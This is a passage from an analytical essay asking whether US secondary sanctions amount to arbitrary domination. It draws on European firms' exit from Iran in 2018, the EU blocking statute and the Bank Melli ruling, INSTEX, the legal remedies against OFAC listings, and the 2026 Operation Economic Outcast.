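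Trade finance is closer to the Istanbul importer's situation. SWIFT put the dollar's share of it at 82.50 percent in May 2026. That figure covers letters of credit and a related service in which banks collect payment against documents, but leaves out the many sales in which the seller ships the goods and sends an invoice. Buyers and sellers who don't know each other well enough to trade that way usually deal in dollars.

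Even so, market share doesn't show what it would cost a firm or bank to stop using the dollar, which Lovett's test requires us to know. A currency could have 80 percent of a market even if all its users could easily switch to another. Sudan's case is better evidence. Its government and banks had a strong reason to avoid the dollar, because the United States had banned them from using it, and a large European bank, BNP Paribas, was willing to help them. Yet more than 90 percent of the letters of credit that the bank managed for them were in dollars.

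## How costly it is to disobey: European firms and Iran

Sudan's banks had little to lose by trying to get around the sanctions, because they were already the target. Exit cost is easier to see in companies that are not the target. In 2018 the United States threatened to punish European companies for trading with Iran, although European law allowed the trade and European governments wanted it to continue.

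### Two disconnections from SWIFT

In March 2012 Europe and the United States both wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium. On 15 March the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned the supply of financial messaging services to the Iranian banks and other bodies on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT had to obey, and it cut off some 30 banks, as DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported. SWIFT's chief executive said that the decision "forces Swift to take action" and called the step unprecedented, according to Swift (2012).

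The EU acted partly under US pressure. *The weaponisation of the US financial system* (Knudsen, 2020) reports that the EU went along after the US Congress moved against Iranian banks' use of SWIFT, and that some EU officials later regretted giving way so easily. Still, European governments gave the order, and they also wanted the result.

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. SWIFT reconnected a number of Iranian banks in February 2016, according to Euromoney's *Banking*. On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and announced that the waived sanctions would return, some in August and the rest in November.

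European governments believed that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. That August the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, together with the EU's foreign policy chief, promised to preserve payment channels with Iran and Iran's oil and gas exports. Washington told SWIFT that it could face sanctions itself if it did not comply with the American ones, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). By then EU law forbade SWIFT to comply, but on 5 November, when the second batch of sanctions took effect, it suspended some Iranian banks' access to its messaging system. SWIFT called the step "regrettable" and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, according to The Times of Israel's *SWIFT network suspends Iran banks as US sanctions take force* (2018).

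### Who left Iran

Most companies had given up business in Iran before November. Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, lists 23 European companies that did so in the second and third quarters of 2018, including Siemens, Volkswagen, BASF, Maersk and Lufthansa. It puts the cost at at least 38 billion euros. That total combines deals, investment and revenue, so the companies' lost profit must have been far smaller.

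Four companies, Airbus, Air France, Renault and Total, account for 33 billion of it, but Airbus is a special case. *Updating the Blocking Regulation* (Immenkamp 2018), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that Airbus needed an American licence to sell its aircraft to Iran because more than a tenth of their parts came from American companies. Washington revoked that licence, whereas most of the other companies gave up business that had never required one.

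In July 2017, the French oil company Total signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, an Iranian gas field, to supply Iran's domestic market. Total said the contract complied with UN resolutions and with American, EU and French law at the time. In *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018), it announced that it would wind up the project by 4 November unless the US authorities granted it a waiver that also protected it from secondary sanctions.

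Total gave three reasons why it could not risk those sanctions. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing operations, American shareholders held more than 30 percent of its stock, and it had over 10 billion dollars invested in the United States. By contrast, it had so far spent less than 40 million euros on the Iranian project, and it said that withdrawing would not change its target for production growth. Total did not get a waiver, and it left the project.

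Total asked for French and European support only for its waiver request. A French company needed American permission to carry out a lawful contract in Iran, much as Pettit's employee needs the boss's permission to speak.

### A break-even calculation

A company in this position faces a bet. Call the value of its Iranian business V(Iran), the value of its American business V(US), and the probability that the United States will exclude it for staying in Iran p. If it leaves Iran, it loses V(Iran) for certain. If it stays, it loses V(US) with probability p. A company that cares only about expected value should therefore leave if

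p × V(US) > V(Iran)

which is the same as saying that p is greater than V(Iran) divided by V(US).

European trade with Iran in 2017 was about 23 billion dollars, and trade with the United States was more than 700 billion, according to The National's *EU’s rearguard won't safeguard global firms from Trump Iran sanctions* (2018). Trade with Iran was therefore at most about 3.3 percent of trade with the United States. A company whose business matched these proportions should have left Iran if it saw more than about one chance in thirty of losing the American market. Washington would not have had to punish many companies to make that risk credible, especially since European banks remembered the penalty BNP Paribas had paid.

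Few companies split their business between Iran and the United States in the same proportions as the aggregate. For a company that sold nothing in the United States, V(US) was zero, so under the formula it would never be worth leaving Iran. The aggregate also measures trade, not profit. If a dollar of sales to Iran earned three times as much as a dollar of sales to the United States, the break-even probability would be nearly 10 percent.

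Total exclusion was not the only possible penalty. According to Immenkamp, US officials could combine several penalties, with options including bans on large American loans, dollar transactions and imports from the company. BNP Paribas kept its access to dollars even after pleading guilty. Milder penalties reduce the expected loss, so a company should tolerate a higher risk of punishment before leaving Iran. But a company that could not survive exclusion would sensibly leave at a much lower probability of punishment than the formula gives, because the formula is for a company that is indifferent to risk.

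Trade figures also leave out finance, which mattered most to Total. Losing American banks would have damaged its operations in every country where it worked, so it stood to lose more than its 10 billion dollars of American capital. If that capital were the whole potential loss, and the Iranian concession were worth the 5 billion dollars at which The National values it, the break-even probability would be around 50 percent and staying might have looked like a reasonable gamble. The actual break-even probability was lower, because the potential loss was larger and the 5 billion surely overstates what Total expected to earn.

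The most serious omission is that a company needs a bank to collect its money. A small German manufacturer with no American customers had nothing to fear from Washington directly, and European officials hoped such companies would keep trading with Iran. But the manufacturer's bank could lose all its dollar business. SWP, a German research institute, observed in 2018 that no major EU bank had said it was willing to take on Iranian business. So even a manufacturer that calculated it should stay in Iran might be unable to get paid.

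### The bank that belonged to the governments

The EU has its own bank, the European Investment Bank (EIB), which belongs to the member states and lends for purposes they approve. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, urged the bank to do business in Iran to help save the nuclear agreement. An EIB spokesman told Reuters that the bank had to remain credible on international capital markets and so could not ignore possible sanctions. In July the bank's president, Werner Hoyer, said that Iran was a place where "we cannot play an active role", according to RFE/RL's *European Bank Throws Doubt On EU Plan To Salvage Iran Nuclear Deal*. He added that no European bank could then do business there.

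The EIB's refusal is in some ways better evidence of dependence than Total's, because the bank was owned by the governments that wanted the trade to continue and had no private shareholders or American oil business. But it borrows the money it lends from investors, and Clingendael points out that it needed access to American financial markets to do so.

### The blocking statute

The EU's main legal countermeasure was a 1996 regulation, usually called the blocking statute, which it had adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran. On 6 June 2018 the Commission added the Iran sanctions that the US was reimposing to the list of American laws the statute covers, and the change took effect in August.

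The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed laws. It also bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets a company sue whoever caused it losses by applying them. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the American laws can ask the Commission for permission to comply. Each member state sets its own penalties for companies that comply without permission.

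The statute had some success in the 1990s. The EU combined it with a complaint at the World Trade Organization, and the Clinton administration agreed to waive the sanctions in return for the EU dropping its case. Knudsen also cites an earlier European success in 1982, when governments defied President Reagan's sanctions on companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline, and Reagan lifted them. In both disputes, European governments succeeded by changing American policy. In 2018 the Trump administration would not change its policy, so the statute had to work by changing what companies did.

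One obstacle was that violations were hard to prove. A company breaks the statute only if it leaves Iran in order to comply with American law, and it can always say that the business was no longer profitable. The Commission had admitted that it usually cannot show which reason was the real one. The only notable prosecution before 2018 was in Austria. In 2007 the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investor was buying it, and the Austrian government brought charges. BAWAG was able to reopen the accounts only because the US authorities granted it an exemption, and Austria then dropped the case.

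Obeying the statute does not protect a company in an American court either. *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan* (2021) describes a 2001 Pennsylvania case in which people accused of illegal trade with Cuba relied on the Canadian, British and European blocking laws. American law sometimes excuses people whom a foreign government compelled to act, but the court held that these laws did not compel anyone to trade with Cuba. The EU's statute has the same gap, because it forbids a company to leave Iran in order to comply with American sanctions but does not order it to stay.

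### Bank Melli and its telephone lines

A dispute over telephone and internet lines tested the statute. The Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, bought these services from Telekom Deutschland for about 2,000 euros a month. It always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without them. Telekom Deutschland belongs to the Deutsche Telekom group, which had more than 50,000 employees in the United States and earned about half its turnover there.

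On 16 November 2018, eleven days after the American sanctions on Bank Melli took effect, Telekom cancelled all its contracts with the bank. It sent identical notices the same day to at least four other customers in Germany with Iranian connections. A Hamburg court made Telekom keep the lines open for the ordinary notice period, and in December Telekom gave ordinary notice without stating a reason. Bank Melli argued that Telekom had cancelled only because of the American sanctions and that the cancellation was therefore illegal.

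The contracts brought in about 24,000 euros a year. A group with one billion euros of annual American revenue would do better to cancel them if it saw more than about one chance in 42,000 of losing that revenue for a year. For Deutsche Telekom, which earned far more in the United States, the threshold was lower still. The statute is meant to make complying with the American sanctions expensive, but the maximum fine in Germany is 500,000 euros. Even if the group with one billion euros of American revenue were certain to pay the full fine, its threshold would rise only to about one chance in 1,900.

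The Hamburg appeal court sent the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which ruled in December 2021. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the court first held that the ban on complying with the American laws applies even if no American authority has contacted the company. It reasoned that these laws can take effect through the "mere threat" of legal consequences, so a ban that applied only after an official order would miss most of what it was supposed to stop.

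The judges then held that a company need not give reasons for cancelling a contract. But if the available evidence suggests at first sight that the company cancelled to comply with American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. Five notices sent on one day to customers with Iranian ties look like such evidence.

Finally, the court held that German judges could annul Telekom's termination of the contracts, and so force it to keep serving the bank, unless this would have disproportionate effects on Telekom. To decide whether it would, the judges must weigh the statute's aims against the probability and size of Telekom's losses. They may also hold against Telekom its failure to ask the Commission for permission to comply with the US sanctions.

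The first two rulings strengthened the statute, but the third may have weakened it for the companies most dependent on the United States. The more a company depends on the United States, the more it could lose by disobeying Washington, and the better its excuse for obeying. A company with no American business has no such excuse, but it also has little reason to obey. The court could hardly have ignored the potential loss, since EU law protects the freedom to run a business and the judges had no power over what Washington might do to Telekom. Hogan, the court's adviser in the case, wrote that European companies faced "impossible – and quite unfair – dilemmas" and suggested that the EU's lawmakers review the statute.

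Later decisions have mostly favoured the companies. Tehran Bureau reports that in the summer of 2025 a Frankfurt court awarded damages to a man whose bank had closed his accounts in breach of the statute, but refused to make the bank reopen them. In 2023 and again in 2024, the Commission authorised Clearstream, Germany's central securities depository, to comply with the American sanctions, although the statute's preamble declares that the American laws violate international law. Clearstream had frozen bonds belonging to the Munich branch of an Iranian bank. The EU's General Court upheld both authorisations and found that the Iranian bank had no procedural rights in the matter, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025).

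### INSTEX

The blocking statute was meant to make it costlier for European firms to leave Iran. In January 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom also tried to make it safer for them to stay by founding INSTEX (the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges), a company meant to arrange trade without sending money between Europe and Iran.

Suppose a German company sells medical equipment to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian grocer buys pistachios from an Iranian farm. Ordinarily the hospital would pay the German company and the grocer would pay the farm, so banks would have to move money both out of and into Iran. Under INSTEX, the grocer's money would go to the German company and the hospital's money to the farm. One payment would stay in Europe and the other in Iran, and INSTEX and its Iranian counterpart would keep the two sides in balance. No dollars would be involved, and there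 would be no transfer to or from Iran for a bank to refuse.

Erästö (2020), in *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions*, explains that state ownership was part of the protection, because Washington might hesitate to sanction a company owned by the British, French and German governments. Seven more European governments later bought shares to strengthen that protection.

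The plan first announced in September 2018 included handling payments for Iranian oil. But when its founders set up INSTEX, they limited it, at least initially, to humanitarian goods such as food and medicine. American sanctions already exempted these goods in principle, though banks often refused to handle the payments anyway. INSTEX's president, Michael Bock, told Erästö that the company could legally have dealt in oil, but that European banks would have stopped cooperating with it if it had done so against American sanctions. INSTEX was designed to avoid the dollar, but it still relied on banks that needed access to dollars.

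The end of oil purchases also left INSTEX short of money, because it could pay European exporters only with what European importers owed to Iran. Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, after Washington cancelled the waivers that had allowed it. Without oil, Europe's imports from Iran, such as pistachios, were worth far less than its exports, such as medical equipment. The governments could have filled the gap by lending INSTEX euros, but they never did.

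INSTEX completed its only transaction, a German company's sale of blood-treatment products worth about 500,000 euros, on 31 March 2020. In 2021 its managers began working towards a French banking licence, which might have allowed INSTEX to process payments itself, but that effort stopped in early 2022. The shareholders decided to close the company in January 2023 and announced it in March.

The European founders of INSTEX and Iran blamed each other for its failure. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), the founders said that demand from European exporters was strong and that Iran had systematically obstructed the company for political reasons. Tehran had blocked every later deal they proposed, according to the Associated Press's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023). An Iranian spokesman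 replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into INSTEX and were hiding their lack of financial independence, the Financial Tribune reported.

Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* accepts that Iran never appreciated what the Europeans were attempting, but puts most of the blame on Europe. Junior diplomats ran INSTEX at first, and when they asked finance ministries and central banks for help, they often met officials who did not want to weaken American sanctions. The article's author had co-written the first public paper proposing such a company, and so had an interest in showing that the idea was sound. But the order of events supports the article's account, since the founders had given up on oil more than a year before there was any deal for Tehran to approve.

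### A free commercial choice?

One objection is that nobody forced Total or Telekom to do anything. Alistair Burt, the British minister for the Middle East, told reporters in August 2018 that whether to stay in Iran was "a commercial decision for a company". Telekom argued in court that it had the commercial freedom to end its contracts with Bank Melli at any time and for any reason. If Burt and Telekom were right, the companies simply preferred a large market to a small one, and it would be strange to call that domination.

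Some companies probably left for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2018 Iran's currency was collapsing and its economy was a poor place to invest, partly because of American sanctions. The companies made real and sensible decisions, but handing over a wallet at gunpoint is also sensible. The important question is what made leaving the sensible choice.

Philosophers usually distinguish an offer from a threat by comparing a person's options with some baseline. An offer adds an option without changing the others, so a person who refuses is no worse off than before, whereas a threat makes refusing worse than it was. If the US government had promised extra contracts to companies that left Iran, that would have been an offer, and Total could have ignored it and kept its business in both countries. In July 2017 Total could lawfully do business in both. After May 2018 it risked losing its US business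 if it stayed in Iran. This was a threat, because the US had added no new option and had attached a penalty to one Total was already using.

The defender's best answer is to change the baseline. If any country may decide who uses its market and banks, access to the United States was a standing offer to which Washington merely added a condition. The JCPOA counts against this argument, because the United States had agreed to lift these sanctions and companies had invested on that basis. But it does not refute the argument, since Hogan describes the JCPOA as a political agreement rather than a formal treaty.

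The threat to close the American market was interference in Pettit's sense, even if the United States had a legal right to make it. Pettit's boss may have every right to dismiss the employee, but would still be penalising a choice unrelated to the job. Total's gas project in Iran was just as unrelated to its American refineries or its loans from American banks. That right may show that Washington wronged nobody, but it does not show that the companies were free of its power.

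### What the companies depended on

For Total, Deutsche Telekom and the EIB, the exit cost was far greater than anything Iran could offer, so Lovett's dependency condition clearly holds for them. It holds less clearly for some other European companies, but even those that needed little from the United States depended on banks that needed a great deal. European governments were dependent more indirectly. They remained free to support the JCPOA, but they could not deliver the trade Iran had been promised, because companies and banks had to carry it out.

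The dollar accounts for only part of this. Telekom feared for its American business, which the United States could have threatened even if the whole world paid in euros. Clingendael makes the same point about European multinationals in general, many of which had branches in the United States that American officials could punish directly. The EIB and the banks that turned away small exporters come closer to pure cases of financial dependence. Total was vulnerable in both ways. Treating the events of 2018 as a measure of dollar power alone would therefore overestimate that power.

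The case is also a weak guide to what Europe would do if more were at stake. Iran was a small market, and European governments chose not to retaliate, compensate companies or put much money into INSTEX. They may have been unable to resist, or may have judged that 23 billion dollars of trade was not worth a fight with their main ally. If Washington had demanded that Europe give up a partner with which it traded as much as it did with the United States, the break-even probability would have been close to 100 percent.

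China, a rival of the United States, had much less reason to please Washington and was willing to defy it. It kept buying some Iranian oil, partly through Malaysia, but it still paid some attention to the threat of sanctions. According to Clingendael, its trade with Iran fell by 30 to 40 percent, from between 3 and 3.5 billion dollars in June and July 2018 to 2 billion in the same months of 2019.

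### Europe's own sanctions return

The quarrel between Europe and the United States over Iran sanctions ended without either side backing down. Iran began to exceed the nuclear agreement's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and talks to restore the agreement failed. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously in breach, which started a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. On 29 September the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) reimposed all the nuclear sanctions the EU had lifted or suspended. As of August 2026 the EU had kept nearly all its Iranian listings, according to its diplomatic service's *Statement by the HR/VP on behalf of the EU* (2026).

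By 2025 the Europeans had their own grounds for acting and were not simply submitting to American power. The Council gave Iran's nuclear activities as its reason, and European governments had sanctioned Iran for the same reason before 2015. American power did help cause the breach, since Iran began breaking the limits after a year in which it had kept to them and received little of the trade it was promised.

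The blocking statute remains in force, but European law now also bars European companies from much of the same business. The American sanctions campaign of 2026 is therefore a poor test of Europe's independence, because a company that avoids Iran may be complying with European law rather than American demands. Total still borrows in a financial system where American banks matter, and Deutsche Telekom still has American customers. The United States can therefore still punish both companies, so by Pettit's test they are no freer than they were before the quarrel ended.

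## Who can stop or contest a US sanction

Total left Iran because it depended so heavily on the United States, but dependence alone does not make a power arbitrary. A household depends completely on its water company, but the company's power over it is not arbitrary if a regulator or a court can make the company turn the water back on. Whether the US power to impose sanctions is arbitrary depends on who can make Washington release a payment or take a name off a list, and whether the targets can appeal to them.

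### The emergency statute and Congress

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then freeze property and forbid transactions in which any foreign country or person has an interest. The Act exempts a few things, including ordinary travel and trade in books, films and other information. Courts have almost never questioned whether a declared threat was real.

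An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. President Carter declared the first IEEPA emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, and his successors have kept renewing it.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot bypass the president in this way, so since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents of an emergency therefore usually need two-thirds of each house to end it, and Congress has never overridden a president to end one declared under IEEPA. Congress has more often pushed presidents to go further on sanctions, as it did over Iranian banks and SWIFT in 2012. A foreign government can lobby members of Congress, but it has no right to a hearing.

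### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. American importers sued, including the educational toy maker Learning Resources. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act's phrase "regulate . . . importation" does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, six of the nine justices agreed, and the opinion distinguishes the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The decision removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs.

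The tariff case is the best recent evidence that American courts can stop a president who uses IEEPA. Relief was slow, because the lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs and the government kept collecting the money. The case helped foreign exporters only indirectly. They had lost sales because of the tariffs, but American importers paid the tariffs and sued the government.

The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) left sanctions alone, because the case was about whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) authorises tariffs, and freezing a bank account is not a tax. Oddly, a president therefore cannot use IEEPA to put a one percent tariff on a country's goods, but can still use it to forbid Americans to buy any of them.

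### How to get off the list

If OFAC lists the machine-tool maker in Pune by mistake, the company can sue in an American court. The court will review whether OFAC stayed within the statute and had a reasonable basis for its decision, but it will not decide the matter afresh. The government may rely on classified evidence that the company never sees. To claim a constitutional right to fair procedure, the company generally needs property or a presence in the United States.

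These lawsuits have no official success rate, but OFAC rarely loses. Its most important recent defeat concerned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The plaintiffs were mostly Americans who wanted to use the service's self-running software. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC could not block that software because nobody owned it, so it was not property under IEEPA. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

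A foreign plaintiff can win a delay, as FBME, a Tanzanian bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, did in 2015. That year a judge in Washington suspended a Treasury order under Section 311 that would have shut the bank out of American correspondent accounts, partly because the Treasury had not given it a proper chance to respond. The Treasury went through the procedure again and reached the same conclusion, which the judge upheld in 2017, less than two years after the suspension.

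European courts have reviewed sanctions more strictly than American courts, even when governments cited national security. The EU's highest court twice ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because the authorities had not given him adequate reasons or evidence. An American judge upheld his US listing in 2012.

A cheaper route is to petition OFAC. The Pune company could argue that OFAC sanctioned the wrong firm, that circumstances have changed, or that it will remove whatever caused the problem, for instance by dismissing a director. OFAC may ask questions, may refuse a meeting, and has no deadline. OFAC says it removes hundreds of names a year, but that figure includes people who have died and names removed because a whole programme ended, so it doesn't show how often petitions succeed.

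OFAC removed the aluminium producer Rusal from its sanctions list in January 2019, nine months after listing it because the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Deripaska cut his stake in the parent company from about 70 to 45 percent, and the companies accepted new directors and regular reporting to OFAC. Majorities in both houses of Congress wanted to keep the sanctions, but the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The US Treasury's *Treasury Grounds Iranian Airlines with Sweeping Sanctions Action* says that sanctions aim at "a positive change in behavior" and not at punishment. That may be a humane policy, but it makes delisting a doubtful check on OFAC. Rusal got off the list by giving OFAC much of what it wanted rather than by holding OFAC to a rule, as a company does when it proves that its listing was a mistake.

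Licences soften sanctions too. A general licence covers a whole class of transactions, and a specific licence covers the transactions of one applicant, but OFAC can suspend or revoke either kind. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*, a law firm's note to clients, lists five general authorisations that OFAC suspended on 24 August 2026. One had let people send money to relatives in Iran through American banks. Users had until 8 September to wind down their transactions, and after that each needed a specific licence. OFAC had already revoked another licence that had temporarily eased restrictions on Iranian oil.

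### What a foreign government can invoke

Any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can bring a complaint against the United States, and Washington cannot prevent a panel from hearing it. But WTO rules excuse measures that a country considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency, and the United States maintains that panels may not review that judgment. Panels have disagreed, and in December 2022 they ruled against American steel tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington blocks the appointment of its judges. The appeal therefore leaves the ruling without force. The EU's complaint over Cuba in the 1990s helped it win waivers, but such a complaint would give it less bargaining power now. Iran cannot bring a complaint because it is not a WTO member.

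The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. Iran could sue over the 2018 sanctions because of a 1955 friendship treaty, signed under the Shah. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States not to obstruct exports to Iran of medicine, food, and the parts and services that civil aircraft need to fly safely. Washington announced the same day that it would end the treaty. A state that wins a final judgment can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but the United States has a veto there.

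Through diplomacy, another government can only ask the US to lift a sanction. The UN General Assembly has voted against the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, by huge majorities, but these votes are not legally binding.

A government can retaliate against US sanctions without anyone's permission, but most of the world's 190 or so governments lack the means. China has the means, and in 2025 it restrained American economic power faster than any court or treaty body has. In September, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, a rule much like OFAC's 50 percent rule. In October, China announced new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers depend on. In November, the United States suspended its rule for a year as part of a truce.

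### Judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over the court's actions against the United States and Israel, neither of which is a member. By the end of that year his administration had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors.

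Nicolas Guillou, one of the judges who had authorised the warrants, is a Frenchman working in the Netherlands. He told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, because of the sanctions. American technology companies had closed his accounts, and he had trouble with banks, including some outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards. The administration had sanctioned her for a 2020 ruling that allowed an investigation of crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged crimes by Americans.

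Much of this has little to do with dollars. Guillou, a European, had trouble paying for a room in his own country because American companies run the booking sites and the main card networks. His bank had the same reason for caution as the importer's bank in Istanbul.

The domestic checks have worked for Americans who deal with the court. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from punishing two American human rights advocates for assisting the court's prosecutor, because doing so probably violated their freedom of speech. The order protected only those two. Guillou and Prost can petition OFAC, but it is unclear what they could argue. They can't claim mistaken identity, since they did make the rulings. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned an earlier chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues. The court's member states protested, but the sanctions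 stayed in place until Trump lost the election and President Biden lifted them in April 2021.

The American defence is that the court itself holds unchecked power, because it claims authority over citizens of countries that never joined it, and those citizens have no vote on its judges. This is a serious argument, and a republican one. The court replies that it claims jurisdiction only over crimes on its members' territory, where foreigners are normally subject to local law. Even if the American complaint is right, it shows at most that Washington had a good reason to act. Pettit's test is whether anybody could have stopped Washington from acting for a bad one.

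Europe mostly responded with statements of support for the court. Slovenia, Belgium, the European Parliament and Guillou, among others, called for the EU to extend its blocking statute to these sanctions, but the European Commission did not do so in the first year. The statute would have given the judges a claim against a European bank that closed their accounts, but it could not have protected that bank from US penalties in New York, as European firms learned when the US reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018.

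### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz to block oil and gas exports from the Gulf, and in April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). On 24 August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to end Iran's remaining economic ties with the rest of the world.

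The US also threatened others that dealt with Iran. The White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) quotes Bessent as promising that any entity laundering money for Iran "will be removed from the U.S. Dollar system". He warned that nations that stayed close to Iran should expect to share its isolation. He also said every country would get a defined timeline for ending business with Iran, but did not say which countries might face penalties. Iran's largest trading partners were China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

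The campaign relies on existing executive orders under IEEPA. Executive Order 13902 of 2020 lets the Treasury name sectors of Iran's economy, sanction foreigners who do significant business with them, and cut off foreign banks' correspondent accounts in the US. On the first day the Treasury named five more sectors: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. It also listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships. Davis Polk judged that the new sectors added little to OFAC's legal powers and mainly signalled whom it would pursue next. The Treasury did not need a vote in Congress or anyone's agreement abroad to expose Iran-related gold trade in any country to penalties.

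Shipowners were in a particularly bad position. Iran was demanding tolls or guarantees from ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, but OFAC warned that foreigners as well as Americans could face penalties for paying, and in some cases even for answering Iran's requests for information.

On 8 September OFAC listed 27 Iranian airlines, which it said were all the active ones not already under sanctions. It also listed eight foreign companies and one businessman that it accused of helping Mahan Air, the largest private Iranian carrier. The companies were in Turkey, the UAE, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and the United Kingdom. Some had allegedly helped to smuggle Boeing 777s. The Treasury accuses Tour Invest, the Kazakh company, only of being a general sales agent for Mahan. Such agents sell tickets and deal with freight companies on an airline's behalf.

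Bessent had made a milder threat in April, when he told foreign governments to stop companies from fuelling, catering for or maintaining the aircraft of sanctioned Iranian airlines, according to The Standard's *US treasury chief says businesses working with Iranian airlines risk sanctions*. On 21 September he told CNBC that companies could not sell these airlines fuel, landing services or tickets, and that any that did could lose access to the dollar system, as Ynet's *US widens Iran blockade to the skies, targeting airlines and service providers* (2026) reports. The threat took effect two days later, when the wind-down licences expired, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

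Several governments acted before that deadline. Azerbaijan barred Iranian airlines from landing, flights from Georgia to Iran stopped, and Mahan told passengers it was suspending its routes to Turkey and Oman at those countries' request. But China said it would not enforce the American sanctions, and Mahan's aircraft were still flying towards Moscow and Guangzhou.

### What the campaign achieved

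By 2 December the Treasury had sanctioned more than 280 targets under the operation, and over 1,700 connected with Iran since February 2025. According to Treasury figures relayed in Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026), the Iranian rial had lost more than 60 percent of its value in less than a year, falling to about 3 million to the dollar, and Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August.

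These results are weak evidence of the dollar's power because a navy was also blockading the ports. In Dominican Republic Post's *Trump’s Operation Economic Outcast at 100 days* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, the economist Mohammad Farzanegan calls the blockade central to the damage because it made oil harder to sell and so deprived Iran of foreign currency. The Treasury itself boasts that no Iranian oil remains at sea outside the blockade, which credits the warships at least as much as OFAC.

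The flights are better evidence, since a naval blockade does not stop passenger jets from refuelling in Baku. By December the UAE, Oman, Iraq, Georgia and Azerbaijan had barred Iranian airlines, according to the Treasury. Some of these governments had other reasons to act. Iran was attacking shipping in the Gulf, and the UAE had moved to cut direct trade and financial ties with Tehran a few days before Bessent's announcement, as the Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes. Georgia had a less obvious reason to act against Iran, and it made its decision in the same weeks as the threat, so that decision looks much more like deference to Washington.

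Amiri (2026) reports in *US hits remaining parts of Iran's aviation sector with sanctions* that in early September the United States sanctioned Golden Global, a Turkish bank it accused of helping Iran turn oil revenue from China into cash and gold. Turkey then took control of the bank and revoked the licence of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. Lebanon revoked the licence of another Iranian bank. The United Kingdom announced that it would presume against granting licences to Iranian banks that the United States had listed, so an American list now helps to decide how Britain applies its own rules.

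The Treasury named the EU and the United Kingdom as partners, and the EU had already restored its own nuclear sanctions on Iran in 2025. Iran's Foreign Ministry called the American measures a crime against humanity and said international law obliged every country to refuse to implement them. Iran had no court where it could make that argument against the United States, and most of its neighbours implemented the measures.

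China was the important exception. At the launch, Bessent explained his reluctance to hit Iran's trading partners immediately by asking, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" Cutting a major Chinese bank off from dollars would hurt American banks and companies as well, and China could retaliate. These risks restrain Washington, and under Pettit's theory they can count as a check to the extent that China could inflict the harm itself. But this restraint protects countries in proportion to the damage they could do. Kazakhstan has no comparable protection, and Tour Invest has even less.

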